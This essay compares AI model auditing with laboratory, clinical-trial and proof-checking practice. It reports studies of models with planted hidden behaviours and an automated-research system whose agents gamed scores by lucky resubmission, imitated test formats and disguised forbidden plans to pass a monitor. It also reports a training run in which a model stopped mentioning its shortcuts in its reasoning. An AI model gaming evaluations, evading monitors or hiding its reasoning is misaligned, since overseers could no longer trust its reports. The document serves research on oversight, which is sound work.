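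One of Smith and colleagues' cases comes from an early version of a published test. A user asks a multiple-choice question about viruses, says the right answer will help make a weapon, and demands a single letter. The test counts a wrong letter as deception. But when the researchers tried this on Google's Gemma 3 27B, it often gave a wrong letter and then explained that it had done so deliberately to disrupt the user's plan. A model trying to trick the user would hardly have told them so. Gemma may have been trying to refuse the request while still obeying the instruction to answer with a letter.

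In another case, they told Google's Gemini that it was Qwen, a Chinese model. Gemini kept claiming to be Qwen and was very hard to talk out of it. If the instruction changed what Gemini believed about itself, Gemini was mistaken rather than lying.

Researchers can try to get around the lack of an independent standard by training a false belief or a habit of lying into a model, so that they know what a test should find. Smith and colleagues had hoped this would work but concluded that it leaves most of the problem unsolved. Training a model to give wrong answers may produce a reflex rather than a plan to deceive. Researchers also have to check that the model holds the belief they tried to plant, usually by asking it. If they also train it to conceal the belief, as a dangerous model might, they can no longer rely on its answers.

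### Auditing models with planted flaws

Even so, planted flaws let researchers measure how often an audit succeeds. For *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) trained copies of Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta, to each have one of 14 hidden behaviours. These included flattering users, inventing citations about AI safety, and subtly favouring Russia's interests when discussing policy. They planted each behaviour in two ways, with example conversations that demonstrated it or with 40,000 invented documents that described it. They then trained the models not to confess, using a weaker or a stronger method, which gave 56 models (14 × 2 × 2).

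An AI agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5 investigated each model by chatting with it and, in most tests, using one extra tool. It ended each investigation with ten guesses about the model's hidden behaviour. An AI classifier counted the investigation as a success if any of the ten was right. The researchers repeated this 16 times for every combination of model and tool.

The agent succeeded in 35.5% of investigations with chat alone and 58.0% with the best tool, which used another AI model to write many different openings for the audited model to continue as plain text. Tools that read or altered a model's internal activity did worse than this tool. One of them, meant to make the model more honest, lowered the success rate to 22.3%. It often led models to admit to faults they did not have, and the agent followed these false leads.

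The agent's success varied widely between behaviours, which the averages don't show. Using only chat, it found one model family's excessive concern for animal welfare in 60 of 64 investigations, but it rarely found a bias towards giving Anthropic's researchers only positive feedback.

Real audits are harder in two ways. The agent knew that every model had a planted behaviour, so the success rates do not show how often it would report a problem in a sound model. It also had ten guesses, and a developer given ten guesses about a real model would still have to find out which of them, if any, was right. The AI classifier decided whether each investigation had succeeded, so its errors would directly affect the success rates, whereas errors in Regnault's mercury thermometers hardly changed his readings.

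### Does a planted flaw resemble a natural one?

Collins asked whether an electrical pulse affects a bar detector as a gravitational wave would. Similarly, a developer has to ask whether an auditing tool responds to a planted flaw as it would to one that arises in ordinary training. *AuditBench* contains some evidence that it may not, because certain tools seem to have detected traces of the planting.

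For example, one tool had the audited model write the user's next message instead of its own reply. On models trained to favour Anthropic's researchers, it produced users who claimed to work at Anthropic, probably because the training conversations had contained such users. When these models had the weaker training against confession, the agent used this clue to find the bias in 14 or 15 of 16 investigations. The best tool overall also did far better on models trained on documents about their own behaviour, reaching 86.6% with the same weaker training, but a flaw that develops by itself may not come with such documents.

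Szablewski and colleagues tested how much the method of planting a quirk matters. They gave small models one of three harmless quirks: false beliefs about baking cakes, a preference for Italian food, or a fixation on submarines. They used seven training methods for each quirk, and adjusted the training so that models with the same quirk showed it about equally often. The most realistic method worked the quirk into the developer's original training data on which answers people preferred. They also made "students" by training fresh models on the answers of models that already had the quirk.

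They then tried several tools that read a model's internal activity. One was an activation oracle, a language model trained to describe in words what another model's activity represents.

| How the model got its quirk | How often the activation oracle revealed it |
|---|---|
| Direct training, average of all methods | 41.1% |
| Direct training with the quirk worked into the original preference data | 10.8% |
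| Learning from another model's answers, average | 16.3% |
| Learning from a model that had got the quirk through preference training | 5.6% |

The oracle's success depended on the training method as well as the quirk, just as the readings of Regnault's mercury thermometers depended on the glass as well as the temperature. The researchers suggest that ordinary methods leave an obvious trace because the training data is written in an unnatural style, while a student model learns the quirk from another model's normal way of answering. Their models had only about a billion parameters, so larger ones may behave differently.

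*How to train your model organism* (Wang, Bau and Wallace, 2026) found that planting a flaw in a model can make the flaw harder to detect, so the detection rate on planted flaws is not a reliable upper limit on the rate for natural ones. Wang and colleagues examined 80 models that other researchers had trained to follow a hidden rule, such as when to recommend buying a car. Training the models to answer only yes or no had damaged them, and some could no longer explain a decision when asked. Wang and colleagues then retrained them by a gentler method. Where this restored more of a model's general ability, the logit lens, a tool that translates internal activity into likely words, tended to recover more of the rule.

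They found a similar pattern in 19 of the models from *The Model Organism Lottery*. The closer a model was to its original state in knowledge and conversation, the more the logit lens revealed about its quirk. These are correlations for one tool, so they do not contradict the activation oracle results. But they mean that a developer can't allow for quirks having been planted by lowering the detection rate by a fixed amount, as astronomers subtracted an observer's personal equation. For some tools, the rate may need to be raised instead.

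Hacking's argument helps somewhat here, because behaviour and internal activity are different kinds of evidence. *AuditBench* trained some models to be sceptical of AI regulation. When the agent could only chat with one of these models, it found the bias in 1 of 16 investigations. With a tool that breaks a model's activity into recognisable themes, the agent saw themes of AI governance and criticism of government. It then asked the model about AI policy, saw the bias in its answers, and identified the behaviour in 8 of 16 investigations. The two kinds of evidence pointed to the same specific thing, as Skaer's two photographs did.

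They were less independent than Skaer's microscopes, however, because the same AI agent interpreted both. Sheshadri and colleagues describe a model that became increasingly enthusiastic during a conversation. One tool gave the agent summaries that described this directly, but the agent misread it as flattery and missed the behaviour. An agent may make the same mistake with the other tools, so a developer would do better to have different models, or people, interpret each kind of evidence.

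A developer could also test tools on natural flaws already found by other means, such as users' complaints. The developer would keep the faulty version of the model and see whether the tools could find the flaw without any information about it. This avoids the question of whether planted flaws are realistic, but the sample would contain only flaws that people had noticed. As with the bubble-chamber film, a high detection rate on those would be little evidence that the tools can find the flaws everybody had missed.

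## Written records, inspection and audit

A principal who can't tell whether a result is right can still check whether the delegate followed the agreed plan, took the measurements that the report cites and copied them correctly. These checks require written records and someone other than the delegate to read them. The United States made both compulsory for many safety tests on animals after a scandal at a contract laboratory.

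### Industrial Bio-Test

Industrial Bio-Test Laboratories (IBT), near Chicago, tested chemicals on animals for other companies. *"Ashamed" to Put His Name to It* (Rosner and Markowitz, 2023) reports that IBT was the largest private laboratory in the country and ran about 22,000 toxicology studies, more than a third of all tests done in private laboratories. Manufacturers passed its reports to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) and the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), which lacked the resources to repeat the tests.

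From 1970 IBT ran two-year rat studies of PCBs, chemicals used in paints, plastics and electrical equipment, for its largest customer, Monsanto. Philip Smith, an assistant toxicologist, later testified that escaped and wild rats ran around the rooms and chewed the feet of the caged rats. Some dead rats decomposed until there was no tissue left to examine, and staff replaced others with live animals without recording it. Schneider's 1983 article *Faking It* describes a room that staff called the "Swamp". Its automatic watering system sprayed the cages and flooded the floor four inches deep, and mice drowned in their feeding troughs.

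None of this was visible in the reports. The finished report showed a complete set of body weights, but when Smith plotted all the weights he could find in the department's records, there were long gaps. He testified that Paul Wright, who directed the toxicology laboratory, filled them with numbers "out of his head".

Monsanto also influenced the results. When one early study turned out less favourable than Monsanto had hoped, the company sent IBT new samples, which it said were purer, and had some of the tests repeated "to arrive at better conclusions". In 1975 IBT's founder, Joseph Calandra, sent Monsanto a draft that called one PCB product "slightly tumorigenic". He changed this to "does not appear to be carcinogenic" at a Monsanto manager's request.

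In 1976 the FDA noticed inconsistent data in one IBT study and began to examine others. A federal court convicted Wright and two colleagues of fraud in 1983, in a case centred on an antibacterial chemical used in soap. Rosner and Markowitz have been expert witnesses against Monsanto in lawsuits over PCBs, so their view of the company's motives calls for more caution than the memos and testimony they quote.

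### The rules of 1978

According to the FDA, its inspections in the 1970s showed that some laboratories' data were not good enough to establish that products were safe. The agency issued the Good Laboratory Practice rules on 22 December 1978, and they took effect in June 1979. The EPA, which had registered some pesticides based on IBT's data, later set similar standards.

The FDA's *Good Laboratory Practice for Nonclinical Laboratory Studies* covers animal tests and other work that does not involve human subjects. Four of its requirements matter most here.

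- Every study needs an approved written protocol that states its purpose and methods. The study director may change it, but has to record the change and the reason, and sign and date both.
- Staff must write down measurements promptly, in ink, with a date and a signature or initials. A correction has to leave the original entry legible and explain the change. The laboratory then keeps the raw data in an archive.
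- A quality assurance unit inspects studies while they are running, reports problems to management, and checks that the final report agrees with the raw data. For any given study, its members must be "entirely separate from and independent of" the people who direct and conduct it. The EPA's version, in the eCFR, the government's online edition of its regulations, has the same requirement.
- The quality unit also keeps a master list of all the laboratory's studies.

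Under these rules Wright would have found it much harder to invent body weights. A quality unit that compared his report with the raw data would have found numbers with no signed entry to support them. To fool it he would have had to forge months of dated entries by several people, and an inspector who visited during the study could still have checked the entries by weighing a few rats. The master list would have helped inspectors catch the repeated tests, because they could have seen that there was an earlier study and asked for its results.

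The rules would have done less about the phrase "slightly tumorigenic". The quality unit checks that a report reflects the data, but it does not make scientific judgements such as how to describe a small number of tumours. The rules also do not guarantee a good design, since a laboratory can follow a protocol perfectly and still use too few rats to detect a cancer risk. The unit's members are independent of the study but not of the laboratory, which employs them and needs satisfied clients.

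The FDA can inspect the laboratory and copy its study records, but the rules exempt the quality unit's own notes of the problems it found. If the unit expected regulators to read those notes, it would have a reason to write less in them.

### Comparing trial data with patients' records

Clinical trials provide the best evidence on how much this kind of checking achieves. Hospital staff record a patient's treatment in the medical notes and copy the relevant facts onto a form for the trial's sponsor. In source data verification, a monitor visits the hospital and compares the form with the notes. Sponsors have traditionally had monitors check most of the data this way. Visits made mainly for this purpose account for up to a quarter of a trial's cost, according to *Evaluating Source Data Verification as a Quality Control Measure in Clinical Trials* (Sheetz, Wilson and colleagues, 2014).

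Sheetz and colleagues analysed 1,168 completed trials. In the median trial, verification led to corrections in 1.1% of the data, while all checks together led to corrections in 3.7%. They concluded that verification has a negligible effect on quality. But the percentage of data corrected doesn't measure how much the corrections mattered, since a wrong date of death can do more harm than a hundred wrong blood pressures. It also leaves out mistakes that staff avoided because they knew somebody would check. Most of the authors worked for drug companies, which pay for the monitoring, and the rest worked for a firm that sells trial software.

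Their figures look different for adverse events, the harmful things that happen to patients during a trial. In the median trial, staff first entered 7.5% of these within a day of a monitor's visit and 11.8% within a week. Some of the entries may have been late for other reasons, but monitors probably prompted many of them. A sponsor's software can flag a blood pressure of 1,200 without anyone visiting the hospital, but it is much less able to detect that a nurse left out a migraine, because the form looks the same as that of a patient who never had one.

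In *The Value of Source Data Verification in a Cancer Clinical Trial*, Tudur Smith, Stocken and colleagues (2012) looked at whether verification changed the conclusions of a trial comparing two treatments for advanced cancer in 533 British patients. Near the end of the trial, monitors checked every patient's records, and the researchers then analysed both the unchecked and the checked data.

| | Unchecked data | Checked data |
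|---|---|---|
| Deaths recorded | 469 | 498 |
| Hazard ratio for survival (above 1 favours the new treatment) | 1.18 | 1.18 |
| p-value for survival | 0.068 | 0.064 |
| Odds ratio for tumour response (above 1 favours the new treatment) | 2.45 | 1.67 |

The monitors found 29 missing deaths, but these were split almost evenly between the two treatments, so the comparison hardly changed. The result for tumour response changed much more, mostly because the two sets of data included different scans. The researchers could not be sure which set was more accurate. The monitors failed to notice that four patients were ineligible for the trial, although the original data had already identified them.

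Checking the survival data this way cost an estimated £21,400. Matching the patients to the national register of deaths cost about £2,000, identified 499 deaths and gave practically the same survival result. The register was also a better check in principle, because it did not come from the hospitals whose work was in question.

A hospital's notes may be false too. In a European stroke trial that Tudur Smith and colleagues mention, one site fabricated data on 438 patients. Monitors who visited the site missed the fabrication, but statisticians who analysed the data centrally found it. Someone who invents a patient can also invent notes that match the form. It is harder to invent numbers that vary as real ones do, and Hitchins caught the two copyists working on the *Nautical Almanac* because their numbers didn't vary that way either.

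The fairest comparison of more and less checking comes from a randomised study, *Risk-adapted monitoring is not inferior to extensive on-site monitoring* (Brosteanu, Schwarz and colleagues, 2017), which assigned 213 hospital sites in 11 trials to one of two regimes. At some sites, monitors verified all the data for every patient. At the others, they checked that every patient existed and had given consent, but verified other key data for only a fifth to a half of the patients, and gave more attention to sites that had shown problems. Auditors who did not know each site's regime then looked for serious violations.

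Full checking took 2.7 times as long on site as light checking, but the auditors found no marked difference between the two in any trial. They found at least one serious violation in 996 of the 1,618 patients' files they examined. Brosteanu and colleagues suspect that complicated or unjustified protocol requirements caused some of these violations, and more visits would not have fixed those requirements. The study left out high-risk trials, so it does not show that light checking is enough for them.

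An AI developer can do something like source data verification by checking every number in a research agent's report against the agent's logs. Software can do this for almost nothing, so cost, the main objection in medicine, hardly applies. But the check only catches copying errors and invented figures. If the agent ran the wrong experiment and reported it accurately, the check will miss the error because the report and the logs will agree. People have to look for that kind of error, and the trials suggest that they should concentrate on the few records that the conclusion depends on and look for evidence that did not come from the agent.

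### An audit system for automated researchers

*Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026) describes a research system at Anthropic with many of the same safeguards. Its agents, which ran on Claude Opus 4.8, looked for ways to train small AI models out of ten kinds of bad behaviour, including deception, sycophancy (agreeing with users instead of telling the truth) and giving in to jailbreaks (tricks for getting a model to help with something harmful). Five agents worked on each problem for up to 48 hours, and each attempt went through the same steps.

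1. The agent read earlier research and its teammates' results, chose a method, and described it in a short paper that contained no results. The system then froze the paper.
2. A monitor read the agent's code and rejected it if it used test data or learned from a more capable model's answers. Another monitor compared the paper with the code and rejected the attempt if they differed in substance, or if the paper left out something a reader would need to repeat the work. If the agent edited the code afterwards, it needed a new approval.
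3. The agent trained the small model for about 30 minutes on one chip.
4. A separate program scored the trained model on three to five tests of the bad behaviour. The agent saw the scores but not the test questions.
5. The system posted the score with the frozen paper where the other agents could read both.

The frozen paper serves as the laboratory protocol, so an agent that gets a surprisingly good score cannot later claim to have expected it for a different reason. The logs correspond to the raw data, and the monitors to the quality unit.

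Chen and colleagues also used a held-out test, which is kept from the researcher and used only to check whether a result generalises. They stored it under a separate user account that the agents had no permission to read. This protects against methods that work only on the tests where the agents were trying to improve their scores. Good Laboratory Practice has no equivalent, because a toxicologist can't adjust a chemical to suit the particular rats it is tested on.

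The agents tried 1,601 methods. For each of the ten problems, the best-scoring method also beat the untrained model on the held-out test. On the agents' own tests, the best methods closed between 26% (sycophancy) and 96% (reward hacking) of the gap to a perfect score.

The system also rejected any method that clearly damaged a model's general abilities, but it tested each ability with only 200 or 300 questions. A score therefore had to fall by roughly 11 to 13 points before the system could distinguish the drop from chance. The ten best methods all passed, though every one made the models worse at following instructions, five of them by 9.5 to 12 points. Chen and colleagues disclose this in an appendix, but a reader who saw only that the methods had passed would not know it.

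### Cheating, and who looked for it

After the agents finished, other AI systems read the complete record of every attempt, including the agents' written reasoning. Claude Sonnet 5 rated how suspicious each part looked, and Claude Opus 4.8 reviewed the suspicious cases in full. They identified 39 attempts (2.4%) as cheating.

In 26 of the 39 attempts, the agent resubmitted the same model, hoping to get a higher score by chance, which one agent described as "just a lottery on a fixed-quality model". In ten, the agent made training data that imitated the format of a test, and in eight it tried to disguise a forbidden plan so that the monitor would approve it. Some attempts fell into more than one group. Only one of the 39, a lucky resubmission, reached the top three for its problem, and none became a method that Chen and colleagues reported.

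The repeats resemble Monsanto's request for new tests. Comparing the paper with the code gives a monitor no grounds to reject a repeat, because the description is accurate and the code is allowed. Someone has to see the full list of attempts to notice the repetition. Chen and colleagues had such a list because their system recorded every attempt, as a quality unit's master list records every study.

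Their audit was weaker on independence. The same model, Claude Opus 4.8, did the research, approved the code and made the final decision on suspected cheating. Good Laboratory Practice keeps the quality unit separate because people who run a study have a motive to hide its faults. Copies of a model may not have that motive, but they tend to make the same errors, so the monitor may accept the same excuses as the agent. An agent trying to get a plan past a copy of itself may also be unusually good at predicting how the copy will respond.

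The 2.4% therefore covers only the cheating that these models recognised. If they caught half of it, the true rate was nearly 5%. Chen and colleagues say that their agents were not trying hard to avoid detection, and that a more determined agent could tamper with the scoring or report only its best runs. A developer could learn more by giving the same 1,601 records to another company's model. If that model flagged many attempts that Claude had passed, people could read those records first.

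### The comparison with human researchers

Chen and colleagues also gave 28 people who had worked on AI safety for at least a year up to eight hours each to propose methods for seven of the ten problems. On all seven, the agents' best method beat the best human idea, and the agents took 6.4 hours on average to surpass it. An agent cost about $4 an hour and a researcher $150.

The agents saw a score after every attempt and could try again, while the researchers submitted one idea and could not revise it. Chen and colleagues say this is why they do not treat the contest as a direct comparison.

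The agents' result was also the best of about 150 scores, and the best of many noisy scores is usually partly luck. Suppose 150 methods are equally good and random variation moves each score by a standard deviation of 4 points. On average, the highest score will be about 2.6 standard deviations, or nearly 11 points, above the methods' true quality. The highest score among four human ideas of the same quality would be only about 4 points too high. The agents would then appear 6 or 7 points ahead even though their methods were no better.

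For sycophancy, Chen and colleagues report 26% for the agents' best method and 12% for the best of four human ideas, so luck on this scale could explain nearly half of the gap. For jailbreaks, where the scores were 67% and 10%, it could explain very little. The 4 points are an assumption, and the bias is smaller when the methods differ a lot in quality. The held-out test avoids most of this problem, because a method that was lucky on one set of questions is not especially likely to be lucky on another.

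Chen and colleagues could audit the work this way because tests already existed for all ten problems. They warn that the results may not carry over to hard-to-supervise tasks, where there is no clear criterion of success and human judgement is systematically flawed. A monitor could still confirm that an agent had followed its plan on such a task, but the evaluator could not reliably score the result.

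### Written reasoning as a laboratory notebook

The agent's remark about a lottery comes from its written reasoning, which many models produce as they work through a problem, before they act. A developer can use this reasoning much as an inspector uses a laboratory notebook. The code alone showed that the agent had submitted the same model twice, which could have been an honest check of a noisy score, but the reasoning showed that it was trying to get a better score by chance.

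A notebook is useful evidence only if the people who keep it write down what they really did, including their mistakes. A developer can easily make an AI model's written reasoning less reliable as a record. Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, describe a training run at Google that penalised a model for taking shortcuts. By mistake, the penalty also applied to what the model wrote in its reasoning. The model's open discussion of shortcuts fell by 61%, and the share of its shortcuts that it did not mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

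A monitor that relied on the reasoning would have missed about one shortcut in nine before the penalty and more than one in three afterwards. It would also have detected far fewer shortcuts and so reported a large improvement. Google cites this case when explaining why it does not penalise what a model writes in its reasoning. The FDA's exemption for the quality unit's notes follows similar logic, because people and models both write less about their faults when the text can be used against them.

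Developers can make the record less reliable even if they never explicitly penalize an agent for admitting that it cheated. Suppose a developer tests two versions of an agent that both cheat on 5% of tasks. One mentions nine in ten of its cheats in its reasoning, and the other mentions half. If the developer measures cheating by counting these admissions, the rates will appear to be 4.5% and 2.5%, and the developer will probably keep the second version. After several such choices, the agents may admit very little of their cheating even though they cheat as often as before.

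To guard against this, a developer needs a second source of evidence about some of the shortcuts. It could set tasks in which any shortcut leaves a trace in the code or files, and count how many of the shortcuts the agent mentioned. Google must have had some way to identify shortcuts besides the model's own account, because it counted ones the model left out. If the share that an agent mentions falls from one version to the next, the developer should put less trust in the agent's reasoning on other tasks, where there is nothing to compare it with.

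### The load on reviewers

AI systems can read most of these records, but people still have to read some, if only to check the AI systems. Those people have more to read as the agents produce more, even if the quality of the work stays the same.

Suppose a software company uses AI to double the number of code changes it makes, and the share it later reverses stays the same. That is encouraging, but people now have twice as many bad changes to find and undo. Reversals also count only the faults that somebody noticed. Users often complain when a program stops working, but a flawed alignment experiment may draw no complaints because it usually produces a reassuring number in a report.

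Reading each of the 1,601 short papers in Anthropic's study and looking over the matching record would take one person about 800 hours, or 20 working weeks, at half an hour per paper. The agents spent at most two days on each problem. Checking only the ten best methods this way would take five hours. This would be the most efficient way to protect the published results, much as monitors in the randomised trial concentrated on key data, but it would reveal little about how often the agents cheat.

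The developer would need a random sample to estimate how much cheating the AI systems had missed. Reading 80 attempts would take a week, and the AI systems would probably have flagged about two of them, since they flagged 39 overall. If the reader found six cheats in the sample, the developer would learn that the AI systems had missed most of the cheating. Having the same models reread all 1,601 records might never show this.

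## Results that are cheaper to check than to produce

Reviewers have less to read when they can check a result without examining the work behind it. Finding two whole numbers above 1 that multiply to 8,051 takes some searching, but anyone can confirm in a minute that 83 and 97 do, without knowing who found them or how. Gaspard de Prony organised the French tables of the 1790s so that his staff could check much of the work almost as easily, even though most of the people doing the arithmetic only needed to add and subtract.

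### Prony's tables

Revolutionary France divided the right angle into 100 parts instead of 90 degrees, so it needed new trigonometric tables. The government asked Prony, who directed the national land survey, to make them on a larger scale than any before. In an 1824 speech, translated as *Baron De Prony's Description of the Construction of Mathematical Tables*, he recalled opening Adam Smith's *Wealth of Nations* at the chapter on pin-making and deciding to manufacture logarithms the same way. He divided the work among three groups.

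- Four or five mathematicians chose the formulas.
- Seven or eight trained calculators used the formulas to work out the starting line for each run of entries.
- Clerks filled in the lines below by adding and subtracting.

Prony said he had at least 70 or 80 clerks. In *The great logarithmic and trigonometric tables of the French Cadastre*, Roegel (2011) compared this with the survey's salary lists and concluded that Prony probably never had more than 20 or 25.

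The clerks worked with differences, which are easiest to see in a table of cubes. The cubes 1, 8, 27 and 64 differ by 7, 19 and 37. Those numbers differ by 12 and 18, which differ by 6, and for cubes this third difference is always 6. A clerk who starts with 1, 7, 12 and 6 can therefore build the whole table by addition:

- 1 + 7 = 8, the second cube.
- 7 + 12 = 19, and 8 + 19 = 27, the third cube.
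- 12 + 6 = 18, 19 + 18 = 37, and 27 + 37 = 64, the fourth cube.

Logarithms have no constant difference, but over a short stretch one of their higher differences barely changes. The clerks could treat it as constant until the small errors built up, so the calculators typically gave them a fresh starting line every 200 entries.

Because the clerks built each entry on the one before, a mistake affected the rest of the run. Suppose a clerk building the table of cubes makes one first difference too large by 1. Every later first difference is then also too large by 1, so the next cube is too large by 1, the one after it by 2, and the hundredth by 100. The calculators had already worked out the start of the next run from a formula and could compare it with the clerk's value. A clerk did 900 to 1,000 additions or subtractions a day, enough for about 200 logarithms, so one comparison could test a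 whole day's work.

The two values rarely matched exactly, because rounding errors also built up along the run. A small slip near the end could therefore be mistaken for rounding error. In some places, Roegel found a strip of paper pasted over the last lines of a run, with new values calculated backwards from the next starting line. He thinks the staff did this to improve accuracy, perhaps when the mismatch was too large, and not to hide mistakes. But if an early slip had caused the mismatch, the strip would have hidden the evidence and left the wrong entries above it uncorrected.

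Prony also had everything calculated twice, and both sets of manuscripts survive in Paris. They are nearly identical, and where Roegel found a wrong value in one, the other almost always had it too. He infers that when the two calculations differed, somebody redid one of them until they agreed. Comparing the sets made them consistent but left errors in both, whereas a starting line calculated from a formula let the staff check the clerks' work against something the clerks hadn't produced.

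Prony recalled that the clerks with "the most limited intelligence" produced the sheets with the fewest errors. He gave no figures and was recalling this some thirty years later, but his method did not depend on its being true. He could hire almost anyone who wrote clearly and then test the sheets, whereas Boyle relied on Papin's competence and so had to choose him carefully.

The government later asked for a smaller set of tables. Prony could have had people copy the values from the large set, but a miscopied digit affects only its own entry and is hard to notice. Instead, he had the clerks calculate the small tables from scratch, which he said took nine days. Roegel thinks they must still have taken the starting values from the large tables.

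### Finding a slip in a finished table

Differences can also expose an error in a table whose entries were calculated separately. The table below lists the cube of 6 as 219 instead of 216. Each difference is the number to its left minus the number directly above that number.

| Number | Cube as written | First difference | Second difference | Third difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | | | |
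| 2 | 8 | 7 | | |
| 3 | 27 | 19 | 12 | |
| 4 | 64 | 37 | 18 | 6 |
| 5 | 125 | 61 | 24 | 6 |
| 6 | **219** | 94 | 33 | 9 |
| 7 | 343 | 124 | 30 | −3 |
| 8 | 512 | 169 | 45 | 15 |
| 9 | 729 | 217 | 48 | 3 |
| 10 | 1,000 | 271 | 54 | 6 |

The last column should contain only sixes, but four of its entries are off, by +3, −9, +9 and −3. In general, one cube that is wrong by e changes the third differences by e, −3e, 3e and −e. The checker can locate the error because each third difference depends on four neighbouring cubes, and the cube of 6 is the only one that all four wrong differences share. The first change equals e, so the listed cube is 3 too large, and the checker can correct it without cubing anything.

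Miller (1950), in *Checking by Differences—I*, applied the method to a table of logarithms with two digits swapped in the logarithm of 19, which read 1.27857 instead of 1.27875. The error is only 18 units in the last decimal place, and a reader looking down the column would probably miss it. But it produces fifth differences of about 180, where the correct table has none larger than 8. Miller calculated that, because of rounding, a check of the fourth differences can miss a single error of up to about two units in the last place, but will catch any larger one.

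He also warned that systematic errors may remain. Suppose a clerk misreads the instructions and tabulates n³ + n instead of n³. The table begins 2, 10, 30, 68, and the third differences are all still 6, because adding n changes only the first differences. The differences show that the entries are consistent with each other, but somebody also has to calculate a few entries independently to confirm that the clerk tabulated the right function.

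### Proofs that nobody could read through

Mathematicians usually find a proof much easier to check than to discover, but only if a person can read it. In 1976 Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved the four-colour theorem, which says that four colours are enough to colour any flat map so that no neighbouring regions match. Part of the proof was a computer run that nobody could repeat by hand. *When is a computer proof a proof?* (Paulson, 2023) reports that a program checked 1,936 configurations, and that people were rightly concerned about errors in its code. The proof also required someone to examine about ten thousand cases by hand. Appel's 13-year-old daughter did much of this work, and Paulson notes that nobody seemed bothered about errors in the hand checking.

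When Haken's son Armin, a graduate student at Berkeley, lectured on the four-colour problem, listeners over forty distrusted the computer, while those under forty distrusted the 700 pages of hand calculation. The younger listeners had a point, because people make slips in long calculations and a program treats every case the same way. But that also means a single fault in the program could affect many cases.

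The Kepler conjecture caused more trouble. Johannes Kepler stated in 1611 that no arrangement of equal balls fills space more densely than the pyramid grocers use for oranges, which fills about 74%. In 1998 Thomas Hales and Samuel Ferguson announced a proof with about 250 pages of ordinary argument and more than three gigabytes of computer code and data. Each had written his own version of an important program so that they could compare the results, much as Maskelyne compared two sets of tables.

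The *Annals of Mathematics* gave Hales's proof of the Kepler conjecture to twelve referees. They stopped after four years, according to the mathematics magazine *Plus*. Hales (2024) writes in *The Formal Proof of the Kepler Conjecture* that they "became exhausted and quit". Their leader, Gábor Fejes Tóth, said he was 99% certain that the proof was correct, but they could not certify all of it. "We failed," said the editor, Robert MacPherson. The journal published the full proof nearly eight years after Hales submitted it.

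Most mathematicians already believed the conjecture, so 99% certainty added less than it might seem. Another mathematician had claimed a proof around 1990, and Hales had published counterexamples to it. The journal also adopted a policy for such cases, under which its referees might not check computer code line by line but would look at the steps taken to guard against errors. This resembles the work of a quality assurance unit, which can establish that a laboratory was careful but not that its conclusion is true.

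### How a proof checker works

Hales decided to bypass the referees by writing a formal proof, in which every step is explicit enough to be tested by a program called a proof checker or proof assistant. He used HOL Light, and many mathematicians now use Lean.

A proof checker starts from a few axioms and a short list of permitted steps. One step lets the user conclude "B" from "A" and "if A then B". The program compares the symbols and allows the step only if they match exactly. A mathematician might write that the square of an even number is obviously divisible by 4, but for the checker they have to spell out that an even number n equals 2k for some whole number k, that n² equals 4k², and that 4k² is a multiple of 4. Each of these steps relies on theorems about multiplication that the checker has already accepted.

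In the proof assistant HOL Light, only a small part of the program, the kernel, can declare something a theorem. The kernel has a few hundred lines of code, ten rules of inference and three axioms (Hales, Adams and colleagues, 2015, *A Formal Proof of the Kepler Conjecture*). Other programs, often very large and complicated, can search for a proof, and if they make a mistake, the kernel rejects the step. Experts therefore only have to examine the kernel closely, and they can do that once for all the theorems proved with it. Lean is built on the same principle.

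Part of the Kepler proof required nearly a thousand inequalities to hold over continuous ranges of values. No program can test infinitely many values one by one, so Hales and colleagues used interval arithmetic, which calculates with whole ranges. One of their small examples is x − arctan x. To show that it is positive for every x from 1 to 2, a program could proceed as follows:

1. Over this range, arctan x is never more than 1.11. The expression is therefore at least 1 − 1.11 = −0.11, which does not settle the matter.
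2. The program splits the range at 1.5. From 1 to 1.5, arctan x is never more than 0.99, so the expression is at least 0.01.
3. From 1.5 to 2, the expression is at least 1.5 − 1.11 = 0.39.

Two short calculations now cover every value. The actual inequalities had up to six variables and needed a more refined version of the method. Checking them all took about 5,000 processor-hours.

The team finished in 2014, after an estimated 20 person-years of work. They corrected hundreds of small errors and found a bug in the original program that listed possible counterexamples. The bug hadn't affected the 1998 result, but it had left two cases out of a draft of the new proof. Because Hales had rewritten much of the argument to make it easier to formalise, the team certified that the conjecture is true but did not certify that the 1998 proof was free of errors.

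Most of the twenty years of work went into writing the proof in a form a program could test. Now that this version exists, anyone can check its main part on a laptop in about five hours. A formal proof shifts work from the checker to the writer, which is an advantage when the writer is an AI system that can produce long, tedious arguments quickly.

Hales learned that it is better to plan for checking from the start. He wrote one of his programs around 1993 without formal verification in mind, and years later he found verifying a translation of it "a very unpleasant experience". Anyone who wants an AI system's result in a checkable form should likewise ask for that form before the work begins.

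### AI proofs in 2026

In autumn 2026, AI companies released proofs of several famous conjectures in this form. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson's *The Mathocalypse* (October 2026) describes OpenAI's proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which implies that for many optimisation problems it is extremely hard to do even slightly better than the standard approximate methods. Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the conjecture for years, said the proof introduces a completely new construction. Referees would normally need a long time to become confident in an unfamiliar idea, but OpenAI also supplied a version of the proof that Lean can check.

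In November Anthropic and then OpenAI released AI-written proofs of VP ≠ VNP, which had been open since the late 1970s. Aaronson discussed them in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (November 2026). The theorem concerns two quantities calculated from a square grid of numbers. For a grid with rows a, b and c, d, the determinant is ad − bc and the permanent is ad + bc. For a ten-by-ten grid, each formula has about 3.6 million products. Mathematicians know a shortcut for the determinant, in which the number of steps grows only as a fixed power of the grid's size. The proofs show that no such shortcut using additions and multiplications exists for the permanent.

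Both proofs have versions for Lean, a proof checker. A mathematician who wants to know whether the theorem is true can run the checker herself, without having to trust the model, the company or the model's account of how it found the proof.

### What people still have to check

A proof checker shows that a formal statement follows from the axioms, but somebody still has to read the statement to check that it means what people think it means.

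Hales and colleagues made their statement as short as they could for this reason. They considered balls of radius 1 and counted how many of their centres lie inside a container of radius r. If balls could fill space completely, a large container would hold about r³ of them. The formal version of the Kepler conjecture says that for every packing there is a number c such that, for every r of at least 1,

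number of centres ≤ (π/√18) r³ + c r²

The fraction π/√18, about 0.74, is the density of the pyramid. The last term allows for balls near the container's surface and matters less as the container grows.

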